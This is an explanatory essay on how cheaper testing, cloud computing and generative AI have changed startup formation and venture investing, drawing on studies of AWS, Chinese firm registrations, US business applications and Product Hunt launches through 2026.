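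New tools may remove the skills problem. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposed and refined changes to a large shopping platform through A/B tests. The agent finished in 8 days, while human experts took 14, and its best version raised sales by 4.8%, compared with 2.7% for theirs. The experts were slightly quicker per round, but they needed ten rounds and the agent needed five. An agent like this could replace the statistician a startup can't hire, but it can't supply the visitors that the tests need.

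### Testing more without learning more

Even a company with plenty of visitors can waste its tests. In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) studied A/B tests at Amazon, where he works. A company that judges its product teams by the raw gain each test shows rewards them for running many small, noisy tests and reporting the lucky ones.

The remedy is to shrink each result towards the average effect in past tests, and to shrink noisy results more. Suppose the true effects of past changes averaged zero with a standard deviation of 1%, and a new test with a measurement error of 2% shows a gain of 5%. The best estimate of the true gain is only 1%. After one part of Amazon began to judge tests this way in 2024, its teams ran fewer but more precise tests. The true effects of their ideas also varied more, which is consistent with teams trying bolder ideas.

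This seems to contradict a 2020 result by Eduardo Azevedo and colleagues, which *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarises. They showed that when a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, a company should test many ideas on small groups of users instead of running a few precise tests. But both results imply that a company should look for big effects, which are also the only effects a small startup can detect.

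The gains from testing also depend on who acts on the results. In the model in Hall and Hasan's *Organizational decision-making and the returns to experimentation* (2022), companies gain least when decisions go through a central process that relies heavily on other teams' opinions, or when every team decides for itself. They do better when teams make most decisions but one authority sets the standard a change has to meet. This is hardly a problem for a startup with three employees, but it may explain why the benefits of testing take time to appear in larger startups.

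### When testing became more expensive

Stronger evidence of cause and effect would come from a change in how hard it is to run A/B tests that companies didn't choose. In May 2018 the European Union began to enforce its privacy law, the GDPR, which made A/B tests harder to run by requiring companies to get people's consent before collecting their data. *Impact of Privacy Regulation on Experimentation and Innovation* (Batikas, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tracked apps in Google's Android store for a year before and a year after enforcement began.

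The number of apps with an outside company's A/B testing tool fell by 17%, mostly because apps left the store. Among apps that stayed in the store throughout and used a testing tool at some point, those subject to the law became 5% less likely to have one than those it didn't cover. Companies therefore test less when testing becomes more expensive.

The evidence on what they lost is much weaker. Apps that kept a testing tool were 0.3% more likely to release a major update in a given month than similar apps without one, and there was no such difference among apps that the law didn't cover. Batikas and colleagues suggest that ready-made tools helped developers comply and so keep experimenting. But the comparison leaves out the apps that gave up testing, which would show most directly what happens when tests become too expensive. A major update also doesn't show that users liked the change.

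### Cheaper software and new firms

Koning and colleagues' data can't show whether cheap tests bring in more founders, because every startup in it had started by 2013. Bennett and Hall (2020) studied entry directly in *Software availability and entry*, though for software in general. They found that as more software became available to an industry, more firms entered it, and its oldest and most established firms became more likely to leave. This went against a common worry among economists at the time that software mainly helps large companies.

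Their explanation is that software lets the same staff serve a wider range of demand, so guessing wrong about demand costs less. Suppose a founder must hire dispatchers for a delivery firm before she knows whether it will get 50 orders a day or 500, which are equally likely. Each daily order brings in $600 a year. A dispatcher costs $50,000 a year and can handle 100 orders a day. If she hires five, she pays $250,000 and takes in $165,000 on average. If she hires one, she pays $50,000 and takes in $45,000 on average. She would lose money on average with any number of dispatchers, so she stays out, even though she would make $50,000 a year if she knew she would get 500 orders a day. If software lets two dispatchers handle all 500 orders, she makes $65,000 on average before paying for the software, and she enters.

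She has learned nothing about demand in either case, but the software has made it safe to start without that knowledge, which can raise entry just as a cheaper test can. Bennett and Hall's data fit this account, since the link between software and entry was stronger where demand was more uncertain. It was also stronger where companies could find IT staff more easily and where labour rules were looser. The departure of the oldest firms suggests that some newcomers took customers from them, but it doesn't show how many newcomers lasted or how large they grew.

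## How investors respond

Once founders have run the cheap tests, they usually need outside money for the next one. Venture capitalists typically invest in rounds rather than all at once. Before each new round, they look at what the company achieved with the last one, such as a prototype, some customers or a drug that passed its first trial. If the results are bad, they can refuse to invest again.

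### Paying one round at a time

Ewens and colleagues give an example of a startup that needs $4 million for a first stage, which it has a 20% chance of passing. If it passes, it needs another $10 million for a second stage, which it has a 40% chance of passing. The startup sells for $100 million if it passes both stages and is worth nothing otherwise.

Suppose a fund has $140 million to invest in startups like this. If it pays for both stages of every startup, it can back ten. On average, two pass the first stage and 0.8 reach the sale, so the startups end up worth $80 million, much less than they cost. If the fund stops paying after a failed first stage, it spends an average of $6 million on each startup, so it can back 23, of which 1.9 reach the sale on average.

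The table shows what happens to the second fund, the one that stops, when the first stage becomes cheaper.

| What $140 million buys | First stage costs $4m, 20% pass | First stage costs $2m, 20% pass | First stage costs $2m, 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups backed | 23 | 35 | 47 |
| Startups that get a second round | 4.7 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Sales at $100m | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

By the same arithmetic as the founder's entry threshold, a startup needs at least a 13.3% chance of passing the first stage to be worth backing at $4 million, but only 6.7% at $2 million. The last column shows a fund that holds only startups with a 10% chance, which investors would not have backed at $4 million. It backs twice as many startups as the fund in the first column and gets the same number of large sales. A fund with a fixed sum to invest gets more large sales only if it can still find ideas as good as the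 old ones.

A partner who looks after 47 startups instead of 23 has about half as much time for each. Investors usually supervise a startup by sitting on its board, so they should take board seats less often when cheaper first stages lead them to fund more startups.

### Long shots or just worse startups

Cheaper first rounds bring in some startups that are long shots and others that are worse businesses, which are as likely to pass the first-round test as earlier startups were but are worth less if they do. Investors' records can be used to distinguish the two by the step-up, which is the startup's value just before the second round divided by its value just after the first.

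The startup in the example is worth $30 million if it passes the first stage (40% of $100 million, minus the $10 million still to pay). Just after the first round it is worth 20% of that, or $6 million, so the step-up is 5. A long shot with a 10% chance of passing is worth $3 million after the first round and $30 million if it passes, a step-up of 10. A worse business with the usual 20% chance of passing, but which would sell for only $62.5 million, is also worth $3 million after the first round. It is worth $15 million if it passes, so its step-up is 5.

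If cheap tests mostly brought in long shots, more startups should fail after the first round, and the survivors should show larger increases in valuation between rounds. If they mostly brought in worse businesses, neither failures nor valuation increases should change much.

### After Amazon rented out its servers

Ewens and colleagues tested this using the arrival of AWS in 2006. Amazon had built the services for its own use, so founders and investors didn't expect the change. AWS also helped some industries much more than others. The data cover 8,961 American startups that raised a first early-stage round between 2002 and 2010, and the 2,815 investors who backed them.

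They sorted the startups' industries into eight that gained from the cloud, including software, media, travel and retail, and 19 that didn't, including drugs, semiconductors and energy. To check the sorting, they counted the company descriptions that contained "online", "e-commerce", "hosting" or "web". Before 2006, 53% of companies in consumer information services used one of these words, while in most of the comparison industries none did. Only 7% of software companies used one, although software made up more than half of the affected group, so the sorting depends partly on judgement. It still seems reasonable, and any startups wrongly counted as affected would make the estimates too small.

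The number of startups receiving a first investment each year rose from about 375 to more than 700 in the affected industries, and from about 350 to 450 in the others. If the affected industries had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had about 480 a year, so cloud computing may account for about 220 extra startups a year.

Ewens and colleagues found that, across all investors, first rounds shrank by 24% in the affected industries relative to the others. When they compared each investor only with its own earlier deals, the fall was 14%. The difference comes from new investors who wrote smaller cheques. The table gives the estimates that compare each investor with itself, with an asterisk on those that could easily be due to chance.

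| Change in affected industries after 2005 | All investors | Investors already active before 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of first round | −14% | −14% |
| Chance that the investor takes a board seat | −3.0 points* | −5.3 points |
| Average age of founders | −5% | −4% |
| Chance that a founder had started a company before | −4.3 points | −5.1 points |
| Chance of another round or a sale | −1.9 points* | −5.2 points |
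| Chance of failure by the end of 2015 | +1.2 points* | +5.4 points |
| Step-up from first round to second | +22% | +26% |
| Sale or listing value per dollar raised | +24%* | +43% |

Investors call this approach "spray and pray", a term Ewens and colleagues adopted. They make many small investments, supervise them little, and give most of them no more money. Supervision fell even though the founders were younger, by about two years on average, and new to running a company, and so presumably needed more help. Accelerators, which are short programmes that mentor a group of startups and end with a day of pitches to investors, provided some of this help. The first, Y Combinator, opened in 2005, and estimates of the number of accelerators by the late 2010s range from 300 to more than 2,000.

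Failures and step-ups in valuation both rose, which fits a shift toward long shots better than a shift toward worse businesses. The step-ups were also larger for teams of first-time founders. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Results for failure, later funding and exit value are clear only for the established investors. Ewens and colleagues could calculate step-ups for only 1,066 of the 8,961 startups, because most companies never publish a valuation or never raise again.

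The step-ups also seem larger than the model can explain. In the model, the step-up is one divided by the chance of passing, so a 22% rise implies that the chance fell by 18%. The share of startups that raised again or were sold actually fell by between 3% and 9% of its usual level. Some other change, such as rising enthusiasm for online companies, may have pushed up second-round prices. It probably didn't cause the whole pattern, because enthusiasm alone should not make first rounds smaller. Ewens and colleagues also found that the effects disappeared when they pretended that the cloud had arrived a year earlier or later.

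Overall, this looks like a wider spread of outcomes, with more failures and more value in the survivors. The evidence is less informative about the most successful startups. Value per dollar raised can rise because a startup raised less before it sold, even if the sale was no bigger. The estimates are also averages across all startups that sold or listed, so one more Airbnb would barely change them.

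### Where the money went instead of cancer drugs

Cheaper tests also changed what investors backed. A startup can find out in months whether people want its web service, but a small first round reveals almost nothing about a new cancer therapy or renewable energy technology. Industries that gained little from the cloud fell from about 48% of first investments before 2006 to about 39% afterwards.

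Those industries lost share, but the number of first investments in them rose, as it did in software. Ewens and colleagues also found no sign that funds specialising in those industries raised less money. Cheap software tests seem to have led to more investments without taking money from complex technologies. They might have received more if investors had not had such attractive alternatives, but the data can't show that.

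The 2013 draft by Ewens and colleagues gives a reason why some investors might become more cautious at the same time. A founder who doesn't want to lose funding early can look for an investor who promises to keep funding the company after a bad first result. Because that promise is costly, the investor asks for a larger share of the company. When first tests get cheaper, the right to stop funding becomes more valuable, and the riskiest startups move to investors who make no such promise, leaving the safest startups to those who do. This would explain why people complained both that venture capitalists would back anyone and that they would no longer take risks, but in 2013 the researchers had not yet found systematic evidence for the second complaint.

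### Smaller first rounds after ChatGPT

Generative AI seems to have pushed investors the same way. *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, a summary from the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School, reports that the venture firms most exposed to generative AI made about 8% more first investments, which were about 12% smaller. It summarizes *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* by Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026).

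Gupta and colleagues started with an existing estimate of how much of each occupation's work a language model could do. They used it to score the startups in each industry and state by the jobs their staff held just before ChatGPT came out. An investor's exposure is the average score of the industry-state pairs where it had already invested. They then compared investors with above- and below-median exposure, before and after the start of 2023, using 15,830 first funding rounds between 2020 and 2024.

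The average first round had been $7.9 million, so a 12% drop is a little under $1 million. The total that exposed investors put into first rounds didn't clearly change, so they spread about the same money over more startups. Investors also did this after 2006, though the increase in number here is much smaller than the near doubling in that period. The average investor in the data made only 0.36 first investments a year, so an 8% rise is about one extra startup a year for every 36 investors.

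The true effect could be larger, because less exposed investors also back startups that use AI, and the comparison misses any change that both groups shared. It could also be smaller. Interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, and investors with a lot of software in their portfolios may have cut back on first investments for that reason. Gupta and colleagues adjust for each investor's age and size, but this only partly solves the problem.

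They expect generative AI to have a longer-lasting effect than the cloud. Renting servers postponed a bill that a successful startup had to pay later, whereas AI that does part of the staff's work saves wages for as long as the company exists. In line with this, startups whose work was more exposed to AI went on to raise more rounds. The paper's headline figures are a 21% higher chance of a venture round in a given quarter and a 59% higher chance of a late-stage one. These figures compare a startup whose work is entirely exposed with one whose work isn't exposed at all, and hardly any startup is at either extreme. Between startups at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure, the differences are about 5% and 15%, and the late-stage difference is clear only after allowing for the startups' earlier size and growth.

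All of these startups began between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so their later funding rounds can't show how the additional small investments made from 2023 on turned out. Most of the startups that received those investments are still too young to have been sold or gone public. So far, generative AI appears to have slightly raised the number of ventures that investors fund, but nobody can yet say whether any of the added ones will reach the top tail.

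### Most of the money goes to a few companies

Judging only by the totals for 2026, investors do not appear to be making smaller bets. Startups worldwide raised a record $698.3 billion in the first three quarters, twice as much as a year earlier (Kommersant, *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026). The number of deals fell by 23% over the same period (Dominguez, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, 2026), so the average deal must have grown to about 2.6 times its earlier size.

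Four companies account for much of this record total. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, its rival Anthropic $30 billion, Elon Musk's xAI $20 billion and the self-driving car company Waymo $16 billion. Together they took nearly 65% of the world's venture money, according to Crunchbase figures that CryptoRank (2026) republished, leaving about $100 billion for everyone else. The whole market, giants included, averaged about $116 billion a quarter in the first three quarters of 2025, so the record is not evidence that ordinary startups are raising more. The *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), from a data company and the American venture capital association, describes the market below the top as unchanged from the past few years.

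Venture funding became slightly less concentrated later in the year. No round in the third quarter was as large as the biggest rounds of the first, but a record 27 rounds of $1 billion or more took about a third of the total, according to Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026). International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) also describes money reaching a new group of AI companies as well as the few large names. Funding was still very concentrated by size, with rounds of $100 million or more taking 87.5% of American venture money in the first half of the year, according to Dina's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (2026).

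Staged funding always concentrates money, but cheap testing doesn't explain a $122 billion round. Huxiu argues that venture money now directly buys the enormous amounts of computing power, electricity and chip capacity needed by the companies raising such rounds. The largest outcomes are growing fastest where building a company has become more expensive. PitchBook and NVCA wrote early in 2026 that the three largest potential stock-market listings might be worth nearly $2.5 trillion, more than all listings so far this century combined. Almost none of that value would be evidence that cheap experiments produce bigger winners.

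The number of ventures that investors are funding is harder to determine. GamesBeat's *U.S. Q4 VC investment results should renew optimism for 2026* (2026) reported that estimated American deal counts were rising at every stage at the end of 2025. Yet Carta's *Q3 2025 State of Private Markets* (2025) counted only 1,131 new rounds in the third quarter of that year, the second-lowest figure in six years. Carta counts only companies that use its software, and it learns of some rounds late. Neither count contradicts Gupta and colleagues' finding that exposed investors made more first investments than they would have if they had followed the same trend as other investors, because both groups could still have been cutting back.

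Small first cheques depend on small investors, who are now short of money. New investors accounted for a good part of the fall in round size after 2006. In the first quarter of 2026, five venture firms received 73.1% of the money that pension funds, endowments and other backers committed to American venture funds. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that new and midsize firms still had difficulty raising funds in the third quarter. If that continues, founders may be able to run a first test for almost nothing but find fewer investors willing to fund a second.

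## How many new firms generative AI has brought, and what kind

Most people who start a business never ask an investor for money, so records of funding rounds leave them out. Registrations and tax records include many more of them. In China and the United States, these records show more new firms since ChatGPT came out, and nearly all the extra ones are small. It is less clear how much of the increase comes from AI.

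### New firms near AI patents

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied the 12.8 million companies that registered in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into 166,156 hexagons of about five square kilometres each, and checked whether anyone in each hexagon had filed a patent for an AI invention between 2010 and 2019. In 10,183 of them, or 6%, somebody had. Their assumption is that people near AI engineers were quicker to see what the new tools could do. (ChatGPT was never officially available in mainland China, but people reached it through foreign accounts, and Baidu, Alibaba and others soon released their own models.)

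The study then compared hexagons with and without AI patents in the same city and quarter, before and after ChatGPT's release. A firm counts as small if its registered capital, the sum its owners promise to put in, is under 1 million yuan (about $140,000).

| Type of firm | Extra new firms per hexagon with AI patents, each quarter | The same, after capping the most extreme 0.1% of values |
|---|---|---|
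| All | +5.0 | +2.5 to +3.7 |
| Small | +7.7 | +4.9 to +6.2 |
| Large | −3.1 | −2.9 |

An average of five extra firms a quarter in each of 10,183 hexagons comes to about 410,000 firms over two years, or 6% of all the companies registered in China in that time. A few places account for much of this. One hexagon gained 9,678 new firms in a single quarter, almost certainly nearly all small, which looks more like an agent registering companies in bulk than many local people starting businesses. With the extreme values capped, the share falls to between 3% and 4.4%.

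The extra founders seem to be less experienced. After ChatGPT's release, the share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years fell by 0.4 percentage points, from 27.5%. It fell by 2.5 points among small firms, from about 18%, and rose slightly among large firms.

New firms near AI patents also had 0.021 fewer shareholders on average, from a baseline of 1.51, and 0.016 fewer executives, from a baseline of 2.03. That is one fewer shareholder for every 47 firms and one fewer executive for every 62. These averages include firms that would have started anyway, so the additional firms could have considerably fewer of both. Even so, AI doesn't seem to have replaced many co-founders.

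### What else changed in China that winter

In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, China dropped most of its zero-Covid restrictions, and shops, restaurants and theatres could plan to reopen. Cai and colleagues found the largest gains in retail, at 1.6 extra firms per hexagon, followed by business services and technology services. Entertainment and catering were also in the top six. Software and IT services, where AI is presumably most useful, gained only 0.06 firms per hexagon, which could easily be due to chance.

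Although the whole city reopened at once, comparing hexagons within it removes the effect of reopening only if reopening added the same number of firms to each one. Suppose a hexagon with AI patents usually gains 40 firms a quarter and its neighbour gains 4. If reopening raises both by a tenth, the first gains 4 extra firms and the second 0.4, and the difference of 3.6 would look like an effect of AI. Hexagons with AI patents do usually gain more firms, because they are mostly in the middle of big cities.

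The same problem affects the split between small and large firms. Nationwide, the average hexagon gained 2.6 to 3.0 large firms a quarter before ChatGPT and 1.3 to 1.5 afterwards. The study's estimate of the AI effect accounts for about a seventh of that fall. A change in company law may explain some of the rest. Chinese owners used to be able to promise any amount of capital with no deadline for paying it, but a revision that lawmakers passed in December 2023 gave them five years, which is a good reason to promise less. Large firms seem to have become rarer before that, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Any nationwide move towards smaller registrations would change the numbers of small and large firms most in the places where most firms register.

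Some of the checks Cai and colleagues ran are reassuring. Places with unusually many non-AI patents had no clear rise in new firms, and comparing each AI hexagon with its five nearest neighbours without AI patents still gave a gain of 4.3. Labelling hexagons at random gave a gain of about zero, but most random hexagons are quiet ones, so this check can't detect the problem. Another check used hexagons where many firms had started before 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI patents. These gained 1.2 small firms and lost 0.5 large ones, the same pattern as the main result but smaller. Generative AI probably did bring some extra small firms in China, but the 6% is probably too high, and we can learn little about AI from the fall in large firms.

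### American industries that can use AI

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, compare industries instead of places. They measured each industry's exposure to generative AI with data from Anthropic, which show the share of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, about each of some 19,000 work tasks. They added up the tasks in each occupation, then the occupations in each industry. Software ranks near the top, and delivery services and mining near the bottom. The researchers then compared industries with above-median exposure to those below the median, before and after the second half of 2022.

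| Measure | Change in exposed industries, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Applications for a business tax number | +3.8% |
| Applications from corporations | +5.5% |
| New firms in a national business directory | +20% |
| New firms of above-median size | no clear change |
| Employees at a new startup | −25% |
| Jobs at firms up to a year old | +7.4% |
| Average earnings at those firms | +5% |

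The first two rows use about 20 broad sectors, each mixing exposed and unexposed businesses, which probably shrinks the estimate. The 20% comes from much narrower industries, but each seems to count equally however many firms it has, so it doesn't mean that a fifth more firms started in the exposed half of the economy. The rise in jobs is more convincing than either because it comes from payroll records. More people worked at very young firms in exposed industries, even though each firm had fewer of them.

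One weakness is that the conversations date from December 2024, two years after the change they are used to explain. Workers in industries that were booming for other reasons might have used Claude more. This is unlikely to matter much, because earlier exposure scores, which researchers built from job descriptions, rank industries in much the same order.

The finding that new startups are smaller is based on Crunchbase firms whose staff Bena and colleagues could find on LinkedIn. These firms had 4.6 employees on average at the end of their first year. Startups with just one employee became much more common in industries exposed to AI, while startups with more than ten became much more common in other industries. Gupta and colleagues found that existing startups cut staff by only 3%. Founders who start with AI seem to hire far fewer people, but firms that already had employees mostly kept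 them.

Cheaper testing probably explains only part of the 20%, since some of these startups exist because AI gave them something new to sell. Among the startups founded in 2023 or later that Bena and colleagues could classify, 43% had a product that depends on generative AI. Almost none of the AI-based startups build their own models, and about 95% rely to a meaningful extent on models from companies such as OpenAI. A founder selling an AI tutor, for example, has a new opportunity as well as a cheaper way to try it. The share of startups that visibly use AI for their own work, such as coding or marketing, also rose, but less steeply. That share is probably an underestimate, because firms advertise their products more than the software they use internally.

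### Founders with fewer managers among them

The American founders changed in much the same way as the Chinese ones. In exposed industries, they became less likely to have been managers and had slightly less formal education. More of them came from occupations that use AI heavily. Their LinkedIn profiles mentioned AI skills more often and raising money less often. They had as much work experience as before, and their previous salaries were no lower, which Bena and colleagues take as a sign that AI isn't drawing in weaker founders.

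That is reasonable evidence about the founders but not about their ideas, because when tests are cheap, a capable founder will try ideas she would once have dismissed. The evidence is also incomplete, since Bena and colleagues could find LinkedIn profiles for the founders of only about a third of the startups.

Carta's figures on solo founders show a bigger change. Among new startups that manage their shares with its software, 23.7% had a single founder in 2019 and 36.3% did in the first half of 2025. Part of that rise may predate ChatGPT. Carta's customers are mostly companies that hope to raise money, and are much less likely than a typical new firm to be one-person businesses.

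The two studies' results differ on large firms, which became rarer in China and held steady in America, but Cai and colleagues measured size by promised capital and Bena and colleagues by number of staff. The results also seem to differ on place. In China the extra firms are near AI expertise, while in America they spread into counties with fewer specialised workers and states with less venture capital. The Chinese study could hardly have found anything else, because it measures the effect of AI only by comparing places with expertise to places without it. In both countries, inexperienced founders in towns with no AI patents may well have benefited.

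### Half a million applications a month

The studies stop in 2024 or early 2025. The US Census Bureau publishes newer, monthly counts of applications for the tax number that a business needs to hire. Many people apply for one just to open a bank account, but the Bureau separately counts the applications most likely to lead to a payroll, such as those from corporations, restaurants or people who give a date for paying their first wages. The table shows monthly averages from two series, *Business Applications* and *High-Propensity Business Applications*, on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site. The 2026 total is approximate because it combines several releases.

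| Period | All applications a month | Likely to lead to hiring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 292,000 | 111,000 | 38% |
| 2021 | 451,000 | 154,000 | 34% |
| 2022 | 424,000 | 143,000 | 34% |
| 2023 | 457,000 | 153,000 | 34% |
| 2024 | 434,000 | 142,000 | 33% |
| 2025 | 468,000 | 139,000 | 30% |
| January–October 2026 | about 525,000 | 147,000 | 28% |

Between 2022 and 2026, the monthly number of business applications rose by about 100,000, and the number likely to lead to hiring rose by about 4,000. The latest month, October 2026, is typical. *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) reports 501,609 applications that month, 34,131 of them from applicants who planned to pay wages. *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports 38,235 such applications in February, out of a slightly smaller total.

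The middle column is flat partly because of how the Census Bureau defines the group likely to hire. In January 2026, after reviewing which applications tend to become employers, the Bureau removed internet sellers from that group for all years. Someone who sells phone cases online with product descriptions written by AI now counts in the total but not in that column, unless something else on the form qualifies them. The change was probably right if the aim is to predict payrolls, but it means the column leaves out one of the easiest kinds of business to start with AI.

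### Was it AI?

Duprey calls AI the most likely reason for the boom. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) cites a note from Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that business applications had risen 24% since ChatGPT's release, most of all in sectors exposed to AI. The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting year, since the total for 2025 was 11% higher than in 2022 but only 4% higher than in 2021.

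The biggest jump in applications also came before ChatGPT, in the summer of 2020, when people had lost jobs or were working from home. Applications were 45% higher in 2022 than in 2018–2019. Remote work could have had a lasting effect, because people who work from home can more easily run a side business. Applications in 2024 were only 2% above their 2022 level, and a boom set off by ChatGPT alone should have been visible by then.

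The newer rise began in 2025. That fits AI coding agents, which build working software from a description and became widely used that year, better than it fits the first ChatGPT. But other things changed at about the same time:

- Interest rates began to fall in September 2024. This may have encouraged some founders, though a business with no staff doesn't usually borrow much.
- From 2024 most small American companies had to report their owners to the Treasury. The Treasury dropped the rule for domestic companies in March 2025, and some people may have put off starting a company until then.
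- Consumers became gloomier. Duprey notes that the University of Michigan's index of their mood fell from 53.6 to 48.0 in the year to October 2026, while unemployment was only 4.1%. People who still have a job but fear losing it have a good reason to set up something on the side.

Some monthly changes in applications are also unrelated to any of these factors or to changes in AI. Retail applications fell by about 32,000 (29.7%) between January and February 2026, more than the drop in the national total.

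Bena and colleagues have the best evidence against these rival explanations because they compare industries with each other, and interest rates and low consumer confidence affect all industries to some degree. Their results got stronger when they left out 2020, and hardly changed when they allowed for industries hit hard by the pandemic recovering at their own pace. They also looked for signs that layoffs had pushed people into starting firms, but found that founders in exposed industries became more likely to come from fast-growing employers and no more likely to come from shrinking ones.

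Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. The industries where AI can do many tasks are mostly the ones where people work at a computer, and so can work from home. But remote work had spread more than two years before late 2022, and exposed and unexposed industries were on similar paths until then, which counts against this explanation. On balance, AI probably did raise entry in the industries that can use it. The national rise since early 2025 came mostly after the monthly data in that comparison end. Nobody has studied this rise as carefully, and a good part of it may have other causes.

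### Counting good firms instead of all firms

Counting new firms gives a weekend dog-walking business the same weight as the next Google. Jorge Guzman and Scott Stern addressed this in *The State of American Entrepreneurship* (2020) by using old business registrations to find what successful firms had in common when they registered. They counted a firm as successful if it went public or was sold for a substantial sum within six years. These firms were more likely to be corporations, to register in Delaware (the state that investors prefer), and to hold a patent or trademark early on, and less likely to be named after their founder.

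From this they estimate each new firm's chance *p* of a large success, using only what is known at the start. The quality-adjusted count is the sum of these chances, or

number of new firms × average *p*

Suppose 1,000 consultants each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a large success, and 10 Delaware corporations with patents each have a 1 in 50 chance. The expected number of large successes, or the quality-adjusted count, is 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.22. If the number of consultants doubles, the number of new firms roughly doubles, but the quality-adjusted count rises only 9%, to 0.24.

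No series of this kind shows a clear rise in quality-adjusted entry since 2022. The closest official equivalent is the Census Bureau's projection of how many business applications will become employers within a year, which also gives each application a probability based on past ones. The projection for October 2026 was 27,867, or 5.6% of applications. It has stayed between about 28,000 and 30,000 in the 2026 releases, despite record numbers of applications. It was higher than in October 2026 in both of the first two months on record, July 2004 (28,718) and August 2004 (34,577), according to FRED's *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters*.

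Becoming an employer is a much lower bar than being sold for a large sum, and AI may be changing what it shows about a firm's success. The projections of how many applicants will become employers are based on how earlier applicants behaved, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026). In July 2026 the Bureau had actual results only for applications up to December 2022. If a founder can now use software to run a firm that once needed three employees, the projections will be too high, and a successful company may never count as an employer. Bena and colleagues used these projections as one of their measures of entry, so that part of their evidence has the same weakness.

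Guzman and Stern's signals could mislead in a similar way. AI makes it cheaper to draft a trademark application or a patent, so more weak firms may come to look like strong ones. Business applications from corporations rose faster in exposed industries than applications overall, which is a small sign in the other direction. If the extra corporations are as good as earlier ones, quality-adjusted entry in those industries has gone up. The test is whether they go public or sell for a large sum within six years, which for a company started in 2023 means by 2029.

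## Solo founders and teams on Product Hunt

Product Hunt records both a product's launch and an early result, its place in a daily ranking based on users' votes and comments. Firm registrations don't show how well a firm does. Kim and colleagues used the Product Hunt records to find out who has launched more since ChatGPT came out and who reaches the top of the ranking.

The sample covers 160,143 launches from April 2020 to July 2025, with 32 months on each side of ChatGPT's release. Each launch page lists the product's makers. A launch with one maker counts as solo, and a launch with two or more counts as a team.

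### More launches, especially by one person

The 40% rise in launches from 2022 to 2023 looks less striking over a longer period. *Product Hunt Pulse*, an outside tracker from hunted.space, counts 39,238 launches in 2016, only 5% fewer than in 2023. Its totals for 2022 and 2023 nearly match those behind the 40% figure. The year 2022 had the fewest launches of any year since 2019. In the table, "featured" launches are those Product Hunt's staff chose for the front page.

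| Year | Launches | Share featured | Featured per day | Top-ten places per 100 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 35,004 | 26% | 25 | 10.5 |
| 2021 | 30,749 | 41% | 35 | 11.9 |
| 2022 | 29,278 | 36% | 29 | 12.5 |
| 2023 | 41,433 | 37% | 42 | 8.8 |
| 2024 | 43,027 | 17% | 20 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 82,669 | 6% | 14 | 4.4 |
| 2026, to 12 November | 192,214 | 4% | 22 | 1.6 |

Launches on Product Hunt barely grew in 2024, nearly doubled in 2025, and have more than doubled again in 2026. As with American business applications, the timing fits the arrival of AI coding agents better than the release of ChatGPT. The site also made launching easier in the summer of 2024, when it added an assistant that fills in most of the launch form from a product's web address. That could have increased launches even if building products had not become cheaper.

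Most of the growth came from solo makers. Before ChatGPT, an average month had 1,319 solo launches and 346 by teams, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. That makes about 20,000 launches a year, when people were posting about 30,000, so the comparison probably leaves out relaunches of older products and launches with no maker listed. Kim and colleagues estimate that, compared with 2022, the ratio was 10% higher in 2023, 23% higher in 2024 and 86% higher in 2025. The last figure, from a log-scale coefficient of 0.621, is the basis for their headline result that solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches by 2025.

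Solo makers gained most in categories where teams had been most common, such as financial technology and subscription software. If one category's solo share was ten percentage points lower than another's before ChatGPT, it rose by 3.2 points more afterward. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that AI partly replaces co-founders, but part of the difference arises because a share that is already high has less room to rise. If the ratio of solo to team launches rose by 30% in every category, a solo share of 60% would rise to 66%, but a share of 90% would rise only to 92%. The difference would be 1.3 points for every ten.

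### Teams had ChatGPT too

The estimates come from a difference-in-differences design that treats solo makers as the group ChatGPT affected and teams as the comparison. But teams could also use ChatGPT, and the data don't show which makers did. The 86% therefore measures how much more solo launches grew than team launches, not how many launches AI caused. If AI also led teams to launch more, the comparison doesn't capture that increase.

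The ratio of solo to team launches can also exaggerate the growth in solo launches. Suppose a site has 100 solo launches and 25 by teams, and AI lets five of those teams launch with one person instead. There are now 105 solo launches and 20 by teams, so the ratio has risen 31%, from 4 to 5.25, although the total number of launches hasn't changed. That is about the same as the 30% average rise that Kim and colleagues estimate for the whole period after ChatGPT. This can't be the full explanation, because team launches rose too, from 346 a month to more than 500.

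The design also depends on solo and team launches having moved together before ChatGPT, and they didn't quite. The ratio was 10% lower in 2021 than in 2022, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues trace the gap to three months in 2021. Without those months it shrinks by about a third and is just short of statistical significance, but leaving out months because they don't fit is a weak defence of the design.

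From 2021 to 2022 the ratio rose by 11%, almost entirely without ChatGPT, and from 2022 to 2023 it rose by 10%. The first year after the release therefore looks much like the year before it. There was no steady upward trend, since the ratio had been higher in 2019 and 2020, and the jump in 2025 is far larger than any earlier movement. The case for an effect on solo makers mostly depends on that jump. (A check in which Kim and colleagues shuffled the solo and team labels 1,000 times makes chance an unlikely explanation for it, but not some other cause, such as the easier launch form.)

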